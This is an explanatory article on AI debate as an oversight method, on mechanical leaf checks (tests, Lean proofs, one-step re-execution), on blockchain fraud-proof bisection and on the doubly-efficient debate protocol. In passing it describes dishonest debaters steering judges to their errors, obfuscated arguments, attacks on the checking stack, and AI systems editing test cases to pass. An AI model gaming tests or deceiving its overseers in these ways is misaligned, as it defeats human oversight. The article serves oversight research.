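# Replacing human leaf judgment in AI debate with proof checkers and executable tests

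## How a debate ends in one small claim, and what a machine could decide there

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim before a judge weaker than either of them, usually a person but sometimes a less capable model. The debaters split the claim into smaller claims and keep splitting whichever one they disagree about until they reach one the judge can decide. The judge's decision on this last claim, called the leaf claim, determines the verdict on the whole dispute.

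Most versions of AI debate leave the leaf claim to human judgment. But a computer could decide some leaf claims by running a fixed program, with no human or model opinion involved. This is called a mechanical check. A debate that ends in a mechanical check gains the reliability of a program, but it also misses whatever the program fails to cover.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes its method as a zero-sum game between two debaters. Both see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal assumes that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, and the paper calls this an empirical claim.

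Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about a change of several hundred lines to a program that looks up entries in a very long sorted list. Alice, who submitted the change, claims that it is correct, and Bob denies it. Bob points to one function, which takes two positions in the list, `l` and `r`, and returns the position halfway between them, where the program looks next. Alice defends the function. Bob then names an input, `l` = 1,500,000,000 and `r` = 2,000,000,000. The leaf claim is that the function returns the correct halfway point, 1,750,000,000, and the judge has to decide only this claim about the change.

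The full case for or against the change would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. The debate follows a single path through it, and Irving and colleagues argue that this path is informative because Bob had a strong incentive to attack the weakest point. If a strong opponent's best objection fails, the rest is probably sound.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about a code change, but follows the dispute through more levels. The dispute moves from a function and an input to one step in a trace of the run, then to a library function called at that step, and finally to which version of the library the production system uses. A human judge looks up the version and decides the debate, though a one-line command would usually print it.

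### Why a weak judge might be enough

The main theoretical result of the 2018 paper is about how much a limited judge can decide with the help of two strong debaters. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and returns true or false. H runs in polynomial time, the usual rough standard for practical computation, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

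On its own, H answers only the questions that it can work out directly. If a debater may hand H a piece of evidence x, the reach extends to the class NP: problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. With an opponent who may reply y, a claim counts as true if there is some x such that H accepts whatever y comes back. Every further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀), so that a debate about a question q has the form

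∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of q, formulas of this shape cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. This is a textbook theorem, and the debate result follows from it almost directly. Alice chooses the values after each "there is" and Bob chooses those after each "for every", so if both play optimally, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true. A polynomial-time judge can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE with such a debate. These problems include simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, provided that its state stays small.

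The paper's example is counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. Asked to split the range, she reports four below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, where there are really two. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15, then 14 to 15, which leaves Alice claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check some additions and test that one number. When the upper limit has hundreds of digits, counting the primes directly is impractical, but the debate takes only a few hundred to a few thousand rounds of the same kind.

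The leaf in this example is already a mechanical check, and the founding paper has others like it. Bisection applies the same halving to a disputed computation until only a single step needs to be re-executed. Some blockchains settle disputes this way.

Irving and colleagues rightly call all this an analogy. The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters lack it, which makes obfuscated arguments possible. These are split into many plausible steps, at least one of which is false, but nobody can feasibly find the false step. The theorem also assumes that the judge is "limited but free of error". Freedom from error matters most here, because the truth of the formula depends on the values of H at the leaves, and the debaters choose which leaf H sees. If H is wrong somewhere, a dishonest debater who can steer the argument to that leaf wins.

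### What a fallible judge costs

In the paper's only reported experiment, the judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them, so the judge's facts were certain and only its interpretation could be wrong. The classifier's errors with random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, where the judge was easiest to fool. Irving and colleagues suspect this clustering is an artifact of the rule that debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels.

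Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can also produce systematic errors in oversight. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that the questions that reach a judge after a debate between trained debaters may be very unlike the ones people normally answer. If so, a low error rate on ordinary questions would give little assurance that people will judge these questions correctly.

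A debater's persuasiveness cannot change the result of a program that adds two numbers, but recent work on debate makes little use of this. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a new protocol that still hands the final subclaim to a human judge, and they observe that all earlier theory also treats human judgment as a black box that answers queries. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training models by AI feedback, the instructions to the judge model state that nobody has tools, including code execution and calculators. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a judge model, prompted by a critic's objection, invented a new test input and reached the right verdict by laboriously tracing the program through it in text.

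### One leaf, decided by reading, running and proving

The body of Alice's function is one line, `(l + r) / 2`. A person who reads it will probably approve it, since it is the formula for an average taught at school. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that a binary search (a search that halves the list at each step) in a well-known programming textbook contained a bug, although the book's author, Jon Bentley, had proved the program correct and then tested it. The bug was in this same line, as *a survey of binary search* recounts. Bob's two positions add up to 3,500,000,000, which is more than 2,147,483,647, the largest value an ordinary 32-bit integer can hold in Java and many other languages.

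Running the function means the reader doesn't have to rely on intuition. In Java the sum wraps around to a negative number and the function returns −397,483,648, which is not a position in any list. In a test run like this, someone executes the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. This establishes what the program did on that input, in that environment. Python's integers grow as needed, so the same formula would return the right answer there, and a test in that environment would have wrongly supported Alice.

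Test runs favour Bob because a single failure refutes the claim that the function works on every input, while no number of passing tests can prove it. For example, the function returns 5 for positions 3 and 7, but it could still fail for larger positions. To defend the general claim, Alice would naturally use a proof.

Irving and colleagues considered a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, narrowed to one inference full of terms the judge doesn't know. They thought a person might still be able to check the logic without knowing the terms, but admitted that this idea would leave readers uneasy. Proof checkers, which are programs that accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, do this kind of checking routinely.

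Lean, the most important checker here, is both a programming language and a system for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The user writes a formal statement, which is a claim in Lean's exact language, and supplies a proof of it. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), compares this design to certificates in cryptography. A person, an automatic routine or a language model can search for the proof, and the search can be complicated and unreliable, because a small core program called the kernel checks the resulting proof against the statement. The reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of code. According to the guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel is small enough that outsiders can write their own version and check proofs independently.

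In Lean, Alice's defence could look like this:

```
theorem mid_between (l r : Nat) (h : l ≤ r) :
    l ≤ (l + r) / 2 ∧ (l + r) / 2 ≤ r := by
  constructor <;> omega
```

The first two lines state that for all natural numbers `l` and `r` with `l` no greater than `r`, the computed midpoint lies between them. The last line calls an automatic arithmetic routine that builds the proof. The statement is true, and the kernel accepts the proof. The result covers infinitely many inputs, including Bob's, but the Java function still returns a negative number for his.

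The problem is that the theorem uses `Nat`, Lean's natural numbers, which have no upper limit, while Java's integers do. If Bob restates the theorem for 32-bit integers whose sums wrap around, it becomes false, and the disputed input proves this in Lean to the same standard. A proof check establishes that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. It doesn't establish that the statement matches what the people asking had in mind, which is a separate question called faithfulness. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes the two questions from the start.

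Another gap lies between a proved program and a running one. Accepting a proof about a program requires trusting only the kernel, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that anyone who extends the conclusion to the compiled program must also trust the compiler. Engineers who take proofs seriously therefore keep testing. Freer and Subramanian describe Cedar, Amazon's language for access permissions, where a 1,700-line Lean model runs alongside a 15,700-line production version in Rust. The Lean work exposed four bugs that testing had missed. Because the proofs are about the model, the team also runs 100 million tests a night to compare it with the production code.

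Sometimes a full run is too long for the judge to repeat. If Alice's search is a brief part of a month-long job, she and Bob can compare their records and narrow the disagreement to a single instruction that adds two 32-bit numbers, with both accepting the state it starts from. The judge's computer performs the addition and gets −794,967,296. Re-executing this step shows only that the instruction turns one particular state into another. That settles the dispute over the whole job because the debaters already agree about everything up to that point. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds on the same idea for computations in which some steps are human queries, meaning questions that only human judgment can answer.

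### Three questions for any mechanical leaf

What does the machine settle? What must a person still decide? What could make the machine's verdict wrong?

For Alice's function, the run shows that one input produces a negative number in one version of Java. A person must still decide whether that matters. After Bloch's post, programmers argued over whether the fault lay in the search algorithm or in the integer type, and whether anyone would have a list long enough to trigger it. Running the code can't settle this, because it depends on what the program is for. Someone must also accept the rule for how the leaf's verdict affects the original claim. Under the rule "The change is correct only if every function is", one incorrect function makes the whole change incorrect. Li and colleagues also consider looser rules, such as believing a statistical assumption if most of the correct published papers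 support it, where one bad leaf may not change the conclusion. Their protocol assumes that all parties agree on the rule beforehand and that people can check it.

A mechanical check can give a wrong verdict if any part of its trusted base (the checker, compiler, runtime and hardware) fails, and debaters have a motive to attack that base. Li and colleagues note that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the test cases so that they always pass. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk uses, including "unaligned AI", it recommends that a trusted party write the statement, that the submitted proof be built in an isolated environment, and that independent checkers replay it. Even then, the verdict depends on the soundness of Lean's logic, the isolation, the tool that compares the trusted statement with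 the one the submission proves, the absence of a bug that affects all the checkers at once, and the person who wrote the statement.

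## Blockchain disputes settled by executing one instruction

Some blockchains protect billions of dollars with the procedure Alice and Bob used when they narrowed their dispute about a month-long job to one addition and left it to the judge's computer. The parties run ordinary software and the judge is a small program, so these disputes aren't AI debates and nobody has to persuade a person. The leaf claim is about what one instruction does to one state of a machine.

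### Two servers and a weak referee

Cryptographers developed the method for a client who needs the result of a long computation but can't run it. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a protocol in which the client hires several servers and gets the correct result as long as at least one is honest. A majority vote, by contrast, fails if most of the servers are dishonest. If all the servers report the same result, the client accepts it. If two differ, the client acts as a referee and questions both until it finds a step that one got wrong. A prototype called Quin did this for Windows programs on live cloud servers.

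The referee has to compare complete machine states, including everything in memory, without receiving gigabytes each time. So each server sends a hash, a short fingerprint (typically 32 bytes) that a fixed function computes from the state. Nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash, so a server can't switch to a different state after sending its hash.

### A trillion steps in forty halvings

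Suppose a program takes 10¹² steps, and Alice and Bob report different final states. They agree about the starting state. The referee asks both for the fingerprint of the state halfway through. If the two fingerprints match, the parties must have diverged later, and the referee keeps the second half. If they differ, it keeps the first half. Say that Bob's run matches Alice's up to step 700 billion and goes wrong at the next step:

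| Halving | Step the referee asks about | Fingerprints | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | match | 500 to 1,000 billion |
| 2 | 750 billion | differ | 500 to 750 billion |
| 3 | 625 billion | match | 625 to 750 billion |
| 4 | 687.5 billion | match | 687.5 to 750 billion |
| 5 | 718.75 billion | differ | 687.5 to 718.75 billion |
| 40 | | | one step |

Forty halvings are enough because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹². If Bob lies, he only changes which half the referee keeps. Whatever he answers, the parties agree about the state at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree about the state at its end. When the stretch is one step long, at most one of them can be right about the result of that step.

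The referee now has to execute this step, but it holds only a fingerprint of the state before it. That fingerprint is the top hash of a Merkle tree, which the parties build by hashing the memory cells in pairs, then hashing the resulting hashes in pairs, until one hash remains. To show that a cell holds a certain value, a party sends the value and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the referee recomputes the top hash. For a memory of about a billion cells, this takes 30 hashes, just under a kilobyte. The referee checks the few cells that the instruction reads, executes it, updates the tree and compares the new fingerprint with the fingerprints the two parties claimed. The evidence the referee needs for this step is called a one-step proof. For a computation of a trillion instructions, the referee compares about forty pairs of fingerprints and executes one instruction in total.

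In the original protocol, a server commits only to its final result. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, point out that a dishonest party can therefore submit the correct result and then defend it badly on purpose. Newer protocols make each party commit at the start to the whole history of fingerprints, and every later answer must come with a proof that it belongs to that history. A dishonest party can then no longer make a true claim lose by giving false answers, and any honest party can take over defending it. An AI debate has the same weakness whenever a debater argues poorly for the right answer. The fix would work there only for disputes about a computation, where a debater can commit to every intermediate state in advance.

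### How Arbitrum uses it

Arbitrum One is an optimistic rollup. It executes transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain, where computing is expensive, and posts claims about the results to Ethereum roughly once an hour. Ethereum accepts a claim if nobody contests it within a challenge period of 6.4 days. If a false claim were accepted, its author could withdraw other people's money. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, estimate the assets at risk at around $10 billion.

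Arbitrum's current dispute protocol is BoLD, short for Bounded Liquidity Delay. According to Arbitrum, it launched on Arbitrum One on 12 February 2025. Before then, only approved validators, operators who rerun the transactions and check the posted results, could contest a claim. Now anyone who puts up the money can contest one.

A claim can cover up to 2²⁶ blocks of transactions, and a dispute within one block can involve up to 2⁴² (about 4.4 trillion) execution steps. A list of that many fingerprints would fill terabytes, so the parties bisect at three levels, as Arbitrum's *BoLD* explains. They first find the disputed block, then a stretch of 2²³ steps within it, and finally one step of WebAssembly, the simple instruction set into which Arbitrum compiles its software. A program on Ethereum executes this step to determine the winner. Berger and colleagues estimate that an honest party needs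 to post at most about 60 moves.

The one-step proof doesn't end the dispute immediately. Each claim has a clock that runs while the claim has no rival, and a claim wins once its clock has run for a full challenge period. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP*, the proposal for adopting BoLD, a dispute ends within two challenge periods, plus a small allowance for computation and a two-day grace period. The grace period gives Arbitrum's Security Council time to intervene if the program that executes the last step has a severe bug. So people don't normally judge the leaf, but they can still overrule the program's result.

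It is unclear whether anyone has fought a dispute over real money on Arbitrum One down to a single instruction. Arbitrum's technical guide mentions a replay of "real onchain bisections" but doesn't name the chain. Optimism, a rival rollup with a similar system, reported in *Protocol Upgrade #7* that every dispute on its test network had resolved correctly, but test networks don't hold real funds.

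### Carrying the method to neural networks

*Specular* (Ye, Misra and colleagues, 2022) notes that Arbitrum and Optimism both removed floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of computing with fractions, from the instruction sets that their referees execute. Although neural networks depend on floating-point arithmetic, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to neural networks for a client who pays others to train or run a model. A lazy provider might stop training early, and a malicious one might plant a backdoor.

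Verde narrows a dispute in two phases. The first finds the training step at which the two providers diverged. Fingerprinting the model after every step would be slow (about 15 seconds per fingerprint for a model with 8 billion parameters), so the providers record only some checkpoints. If they record 20, the referee finds the first one that differs, and both providers rerun the stretch before it with 20 more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until a single step remains. The reruns add less than 6% to the original training. With 100 checkpoints they add less than 1.1%, but storage for the same model grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

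In the second phase, the referee looks inside the training step, which is a graph of operators such as matrix multiplications, arranged in an agreed order. For each operator, the providers record its type, its connections, and fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first record on which they differ. If they disagree about the graph's structure, the referee consults the model that the client specified. If they disagree about an input, a Merkle proof or an earlier record that both accept shows who is right. The referee has to run the operator only when they disagree about the output alone. Running it takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

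All this assumes that two honest providers get bit-for-bit identical results. On different hardware they often don't, because floating-point arithmetic rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because rounding the first sum drops the 1, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) equals 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum among many parallel threads, and different GPU models split it differently. Two honest providers with different GPUs would then report different fingerprints, and bisection would lead the referee to an operator where neither had cheated. The referee would convict whichever one had hardware unlike its own. Tolerating small differences would avoid this, but would also let a dishonest provider make small changes undetected.

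Verde's answer is a library called RepOps, which fixes the order of operations wherever the order affects the result. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms. RepOps computes different entries in parallel, as usual, but adds up the terms of each entry one after another. This gives up some of the GPU's speed. Arun and colleagues measured the extra running time against the standard PyTorch software:

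| Model | GPU | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

Because at least two providers do the work, the total computing time is at least double these running times. With two providers, training the 1-billion-parameter Llama takes about 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary training run on the A100, and about 9.5 times as much on the T4. Cryptographic proofs of correct execution need only one provider, but Arun and colleagues say they take 10,000 times the computation or more.

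An AI debate could use such a check when the debaters disagree about an experiment, for example about whether a training recipe produced a particular model. The judge would run one operator and wouldn't need to trust either side's report. For now this works only for small experiments, because RepOps guarantees identical results only when each provider uses a single GPU and 32-bit numbers. Large training runs use many GPUs and often a lower precision.

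### Someone has to object

The method works only if the parties agree on the program and its input, and if every step has exactly one correct outcome. Human queries in a debate aren't guaranteed to have one. The method also needs an honest challenger who is watching, has a reason to act and can pay for every move. If all the providers in Verde cheat, the referee will still accept one of their results.

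Checking claims costs a validator money, because it has to rerun everything. As long as every claim is true, this work earns nothing, and a validator who skips it loses nothing. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that letting anyone be a validator, as Arbitrum does, gives nobody a reason to become one. Posting a claim on Arbitrum One also requires a deposit of 3,600 ether, and the two lower levels of a dispute require further deposits of 555 and 79 ether. The Arbitrum Foundation proposed to refund honest defenders' costs, pay them a bounty from the loser's deposit, and pay a fee to whoever is currently posting claims. None of these payments rewards a validator for checking a claim and finding it correct.

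One remedy is to pay validators for proving that they have run the computation. But one operator can run it once and collect the reward under many names. Anchuri and colleagues calculate when this becomes attractive. Let c be the cost of running a node and d the extra cost of each additional name. If the total reward doesn't shrink as names are added, the number A of independent operators, each using only one name, can be at most

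A ≤ 1 + 2d/c

When extra names are cheap, an existing operator can add one for less than a newcomer would spend on a node, so the reward leads to more names but few new operators. On Arbitrum One, Anchuri and colleagues put d at $0.91 an hour under the default settings of the scheme they studied. With those settings, the scheme supports only two independent operators. Requiring proofs about a record 16 times as long raises the limit to 29. A reward that shrinks once there are too many names supports 30 without requiring proofs about the longer record.

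In *Looking for Attention*, Lee (2025) proposes spot checks instead. A program on Ethereum occasionally picks a validator at random and requires it to submit two hashes that only someone who has computed the latest state should know. Validators who don't answer pay a fine. In Lee's model, fines below $1,000 and tests on fewer than 1% of claims are enough to keep all validators attentive. The model assumes that all validators are alike and that the dispute game works.

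Larger rewards for successful challenges can help a cheat, who can post a false claim under one name, challenge it under another, and collect the reward. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows that giving the winner a share α of the loser's deposit D limits the cheat's loss to (1 − α)D, which is zero when α = 1. A cheat without a second name could auction the right to win the dispute, and competing challengers would bid nearly all of their reward to the cheat. Arbitrum guards against self-challenges by confiscating the loser's deposit and offering defenders only 1% of it. This makes a failed attack expensive but leaves honest challengers with little to gain.

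An alert and well-funded challenger must still get its moves onto Ethereum. Whoever assembles the next block decides which transactions go into it, and an attacker can bribe them to leave the challenger's move out. Berger and colleagues model this as a bidding war over T blocks, in which the defender must place N moves. A defender with budget D can offer D/N for each move. To win, the attacker has to match that offer in all but N − 1 of the blocks, so the attacker wins exactly when its budget A satisfies

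A ≥ D × (T − N + 1)/N

A one-week challenge period spans about 50,000 blocks, so in a dispute with 60 moves the attacker must outspend the defender by a factor of about 832. Against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion, the defender needs about $12 million. This falls to $5.6 million if around 2% of block producers follow Ethereum's default rules, under which censorship costs far more. The long challenge period therefore gives the defender a large advantage, but a defender with less money than this can still lose with a correct claim. The defender may need less than these figures because the model assumes the attacker sees every offer before responding, or more because it leaves out attackers who open several disputes at once.

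In an exhaustion attack, the attacker opens many disputes by posting false claims until the honest side can no longer afford to answer them all. In a 2024 talk, *Fraud proofs war*, Donno said that such attacks greatly complicate the idea that a single honest challenger can protect a rollup. Nehab and colleagues, whose own protocol competes with BoLD, claim that an attacker with 6.5 times the defenders' funds could exhaust them and win.

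A laboratory that runs an AI debate controls when each side speaks, so it needn't worry about bribed block producers, and it can reward both debaters directly. It still has to pay for a second debater that actually redoes the work. Arun and colleagues warn that providers may collude or suffer related faults, for example because they use the same data centre. Two copies of one model are a more extreme case, since they may make the same mistake and never disagree.

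### A correct run of the wrong program

These games can prove that a program ran correctly on a given input, but not that it was the right program. Ye and colleagues make this criticism of Arbitrum and Optimism, whose referees enforce the behaviour of one compiled program, even where that differs from the written specification. If the program has a bug, honest validators all reproduce it, and nobody disputes the result. The trusted base therefore includes the program's source code, the compiler and the tool that fingerprints the compiled version. The version used in disputes also differs slightly from the one validators normally run, because developers replace the parts that handle input, output and anything non-deterministic.

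Specular, Ye and colleagues' alternative, bisects the steps defined in Ethereum's specification, so validators running independently written software can dispute each other's results. Ye and colleagues adapted two existing Ethereum programs by changing 99 lines in one and 148 in the other. A bug in one program would show up as a disagreement, and one correct program would be enough to win the dispute. But independently written programs sometimes share bugs, and all of them would reproduce a mistake in the specification. Ceresa and Sánchez, in *Towards a Mechanization of Fraud Proof Games in Lean*, are formalising the games themselves. That could reveal errors in the rules of a dispute, but someone would still have to choose the program under dispute.

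Suppose a client hires two honest servers to run Alice's Java function on Bob's input. The function should return a position in a list, but both servers return −397,483,648. Because they agree, the referee never executes an instruction, and the client accepts the invalid result.

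## A debate protocol that separates machine steps from human judgments

Alice and Bob could settle their dispute about a month-long job by running one instruction because every step of the job was an instruction. Much of the work people want to give AI systems also requires judgment. A program can count the clauses of a contract, but only a reader can say whether a clause is ambiguous. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a protocol called doubly-efficient debate for such mixed tasks. When the debaters disagree, the judge runs one step of the computation if the dispute is about a computation and asks people if it is about a judgment.

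### A literature review with two kinds of step

Their example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. A simplified version could look like this:

```
relevant = 0
positive = 0
for paper in papers:
    if ask_person("Is this a relevant trial without clear flaws?", paper):
        relevant = relevant + 1
        if paper.score_with_caffeine > paper.score_without:
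            positive = positive + 1
return positive > relevant / 2
```

The program makes one human query per paper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this query as a call to an oracle, a black box that returns only an answer. They treat search results and sensor readings the same way, because the program can't compute those either. The counting, the comparisons and the final division are machine steps.

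Suppose there are 2,000 papers and Alice claims the program returns yes. She writes a complete record of the run, including every human answer and every value of the two counters. Bob names one line he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that line and the earlier entries it depends on.

Bob might object that the first counter jumps from 47 to 49. The judge's computer then checks that step by adding 1 to 47, without asking anyone. Or he might object to the "yes" for paper 902, because the students in that study chose for themselves whether to drink coffee. A person then reads paper 902 and answers the program's question about it. Either way, people answer at most one question instead of 2,000.

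Checking one line is enough because if Alice's result is false, at least one line in the record doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by redoing the run himself.

This settles whether Alice followed the program, but not whether the program is a good way to review the literature, which it isn't, because it ignores the size of each study and each effect. In another version of the protocol, Alice proposes the plan herself and justifies each step. The judge's instructions then begin with checking that every step of the plan is clearly correct, so Bob can attack the plan as well as its execution. Each attack on the plan leads to another human query.

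### What the theorem guarantees

Let T be the number of steps in the run and l the length of a human query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following bounds, where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of":

| | Bound |
|---|---|
| Time for each honest debater | O(T log T) |
| Time for the judge | O(l log T) |
| Human queries by the judge | O(1), in fact at most one |

The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to do the task once, and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater might need unlimited computing power too.

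The bounds depend on cross-examination, in which the judge may look up any part of the record without reading the rest, and the participants may question separate copies of a debater that can't coordinate their answers. Without cross-examination, the debaters can use bisection instead. The judge still asks at most one human query, but has to read descriptions of the program's whole memory, so the time grows to O(S log T) for a program that uses S units of memory.

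Alice and Bob use what they learned in training to predict what people would say about the 2,000 papers, rather than asking them. Only the judge's queries go to real people, so the number of human answers per training debate stays the same however long the task gets. After training, nobody is asked, and the user accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. The protocol assumes that the debaters predict human judgments very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate them.

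### When people give different answers

Two careful readers may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. In a second protocol, each human query therefore has a probability of getting a yes, which Alice must state. Suppose she claims that a reader would find a clear flaw in a study with probability 3/4. The program needs a definite answer before it can continue, so the debaters draw one at random. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, and the answer is yes if it is at most 3/4. If either debater picks at random, the other can't change the probability of a yes.

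Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then asks many people this question, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4.

How close it must be depends on how sensitive the program's result is to human answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a Lipschitz constant K. If the probability of a yes changes by at most ε on every question, the probability that the program returns yes changes by at most Kε. A program that asks one question and returns the answer has K = 1. A program that asks ten questions, each certain to get a yes, and returns yes only if every answer is yes has K = 10, because small changes in the ten probabilities add up.

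The protocol sets d = ⌈150K⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The judge collects

r = 192 d² ln 100

answers to the disputed question and rejects Alice's probability if it is off by 1/(4d) or more. The stated constants give these numbers:

| K | d | Alice's probability may be off by | Human answers to one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 1.7 percentage points | about 199,000 |
| 1 | 150 | 0.17 percentage points | about 19.9 million |
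| 10 | 1,500 | 0.017 percentage points | about 2 billion |

Even the figure in the first row relies on the favorable assumption that people hardly influence the result. With K = 0.1, reversing every human answer would change the probability of a yes by at most 10 percentage points. The theorem covers programs that return yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no. Human answers can move a program from one range to the other only if K is greater than 1/3, and the formula then requires at least 2.3 million answers. For the caffeine review with K = 1, settling this one dispute would take about 10,000 times as many answers as asking one person about each of the 2,000 papers.

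These constants come from a proof and don't estimate the human effort needed in practice. The proof uses round numbers and a loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, gives the same assurance with a sixth of the answers, or 3.3 million for K = 1. The theorem establishes that the number of human answers grows with K² and doesn't depend on T. So the protocol saves human effort only when the program is long and its result doesn't depend on small shifts in opinion.

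The guarantee is also weaker than in the first protocol. An honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is true, and a dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 2/5 when it is false. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap.

This is one of the few results about debate that a proof checker has accepted. According to the *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version covers the protocol's correctness and counts each participant's queries, but leaves out memory use and the time ordinary steps take. Its constants differ from the published ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers in doubt to trust the Lean version. Lean can't check the assumption that people answer independently and with fixed probabilities.

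### Why one debater isn't enough

If the task consisted only of machine steps, the judge wouldn't need Bob. A 1992 theorem by Shamir shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the result of any computation in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches. Later work reduced the prover's effort to a practical order of growth for shorter computations. These methods rewrite the steps of a program as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who lies about one step has wrong values almost everywhere. A check at a random point will therefore very likely expose the lie.

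There is no known formula for a human judgment that could be rewritten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 1994 results showing that the main theorems about single provers are false when the computation can query a black box.

Human queries make the second debater necessary. Suppose a program asks people a million different questions and returns yes only if every answer is yes. One answer is no, but Alice claims they are all yes. If the judge asks people 1,000 of the questions, chosen at random, the chance of missing the no is 99.9%. Interrogating Alice doesn't help, since she can reply exactly as she would if every answer were yes. Bob, the second debater, can name the question whose answer is no.

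There are exceptions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, starts from the concern that real debaters may differ in ability and may both be untruthful. It recovers proofs with a single prover in two special settings.

In the first, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the program with a million questions returns yes if most answers are yes, and Alice claims that two thirds are. If the true result is no, at least a quarter of her claimed yeses are false. If the judge checks 20 of her claimed yeses at random, the chance of missing every false one is at most 0.3%. The full result is much more general and also covers programs whose later questions depend on earlier answers.

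In the second setting, the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial, so the algebraic methods work again. This could suit some structured sources of data, but there is no reason to think that human judgment works this way. The guarantee is also weaker, because it is what cryptographers call an argument, which is secure only against provers with limited computing power. For robust computations, *How to Avoid Debate* gives arguments and also proofs, which hold against any prover.

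### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her whole argument. For a large code change, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, down to steps that a person could judge. In the recursive debates of the 2018 proposal, she only has to elaborate the parts that Bob challenges, which takes far less work but allows obfuscated arguments.

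The standard example is about prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. She only needs to show that no number from 2 to 89 divides it, and the debaters repeatedly halve this range as they did when counting primes. Bob knows that 8,051 = 83 × 97, so he always picks the half that contains 83, until Alice has to claim that 83 doesn't divide 8,051. The judge checks that claim with one division and rules for Bob.

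Now let the number be the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each. Bob can still use the fast Miller–Rabin test to show that the number isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal a divisor, and nobody knows a practical way to find one for a number this large. Much of modern cryptography depends on this difficulty. When Alice splits the range, Bob knows that one half contains a divisor but not which half. He has to guess about a thousand times in a row, so Alice wins. She may not know where the flaw is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments also arose unprompted in earlier experiments, which Barnes described in 2020.

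The leaf in this example is a single division, which a machine can check perfectly. Alice still wins, because there are about 10³⁰⁰ possible leaves and Bob can't find the one that would expose her. Replacing the human judge at the leaf with a program doesn't help Bob find it.

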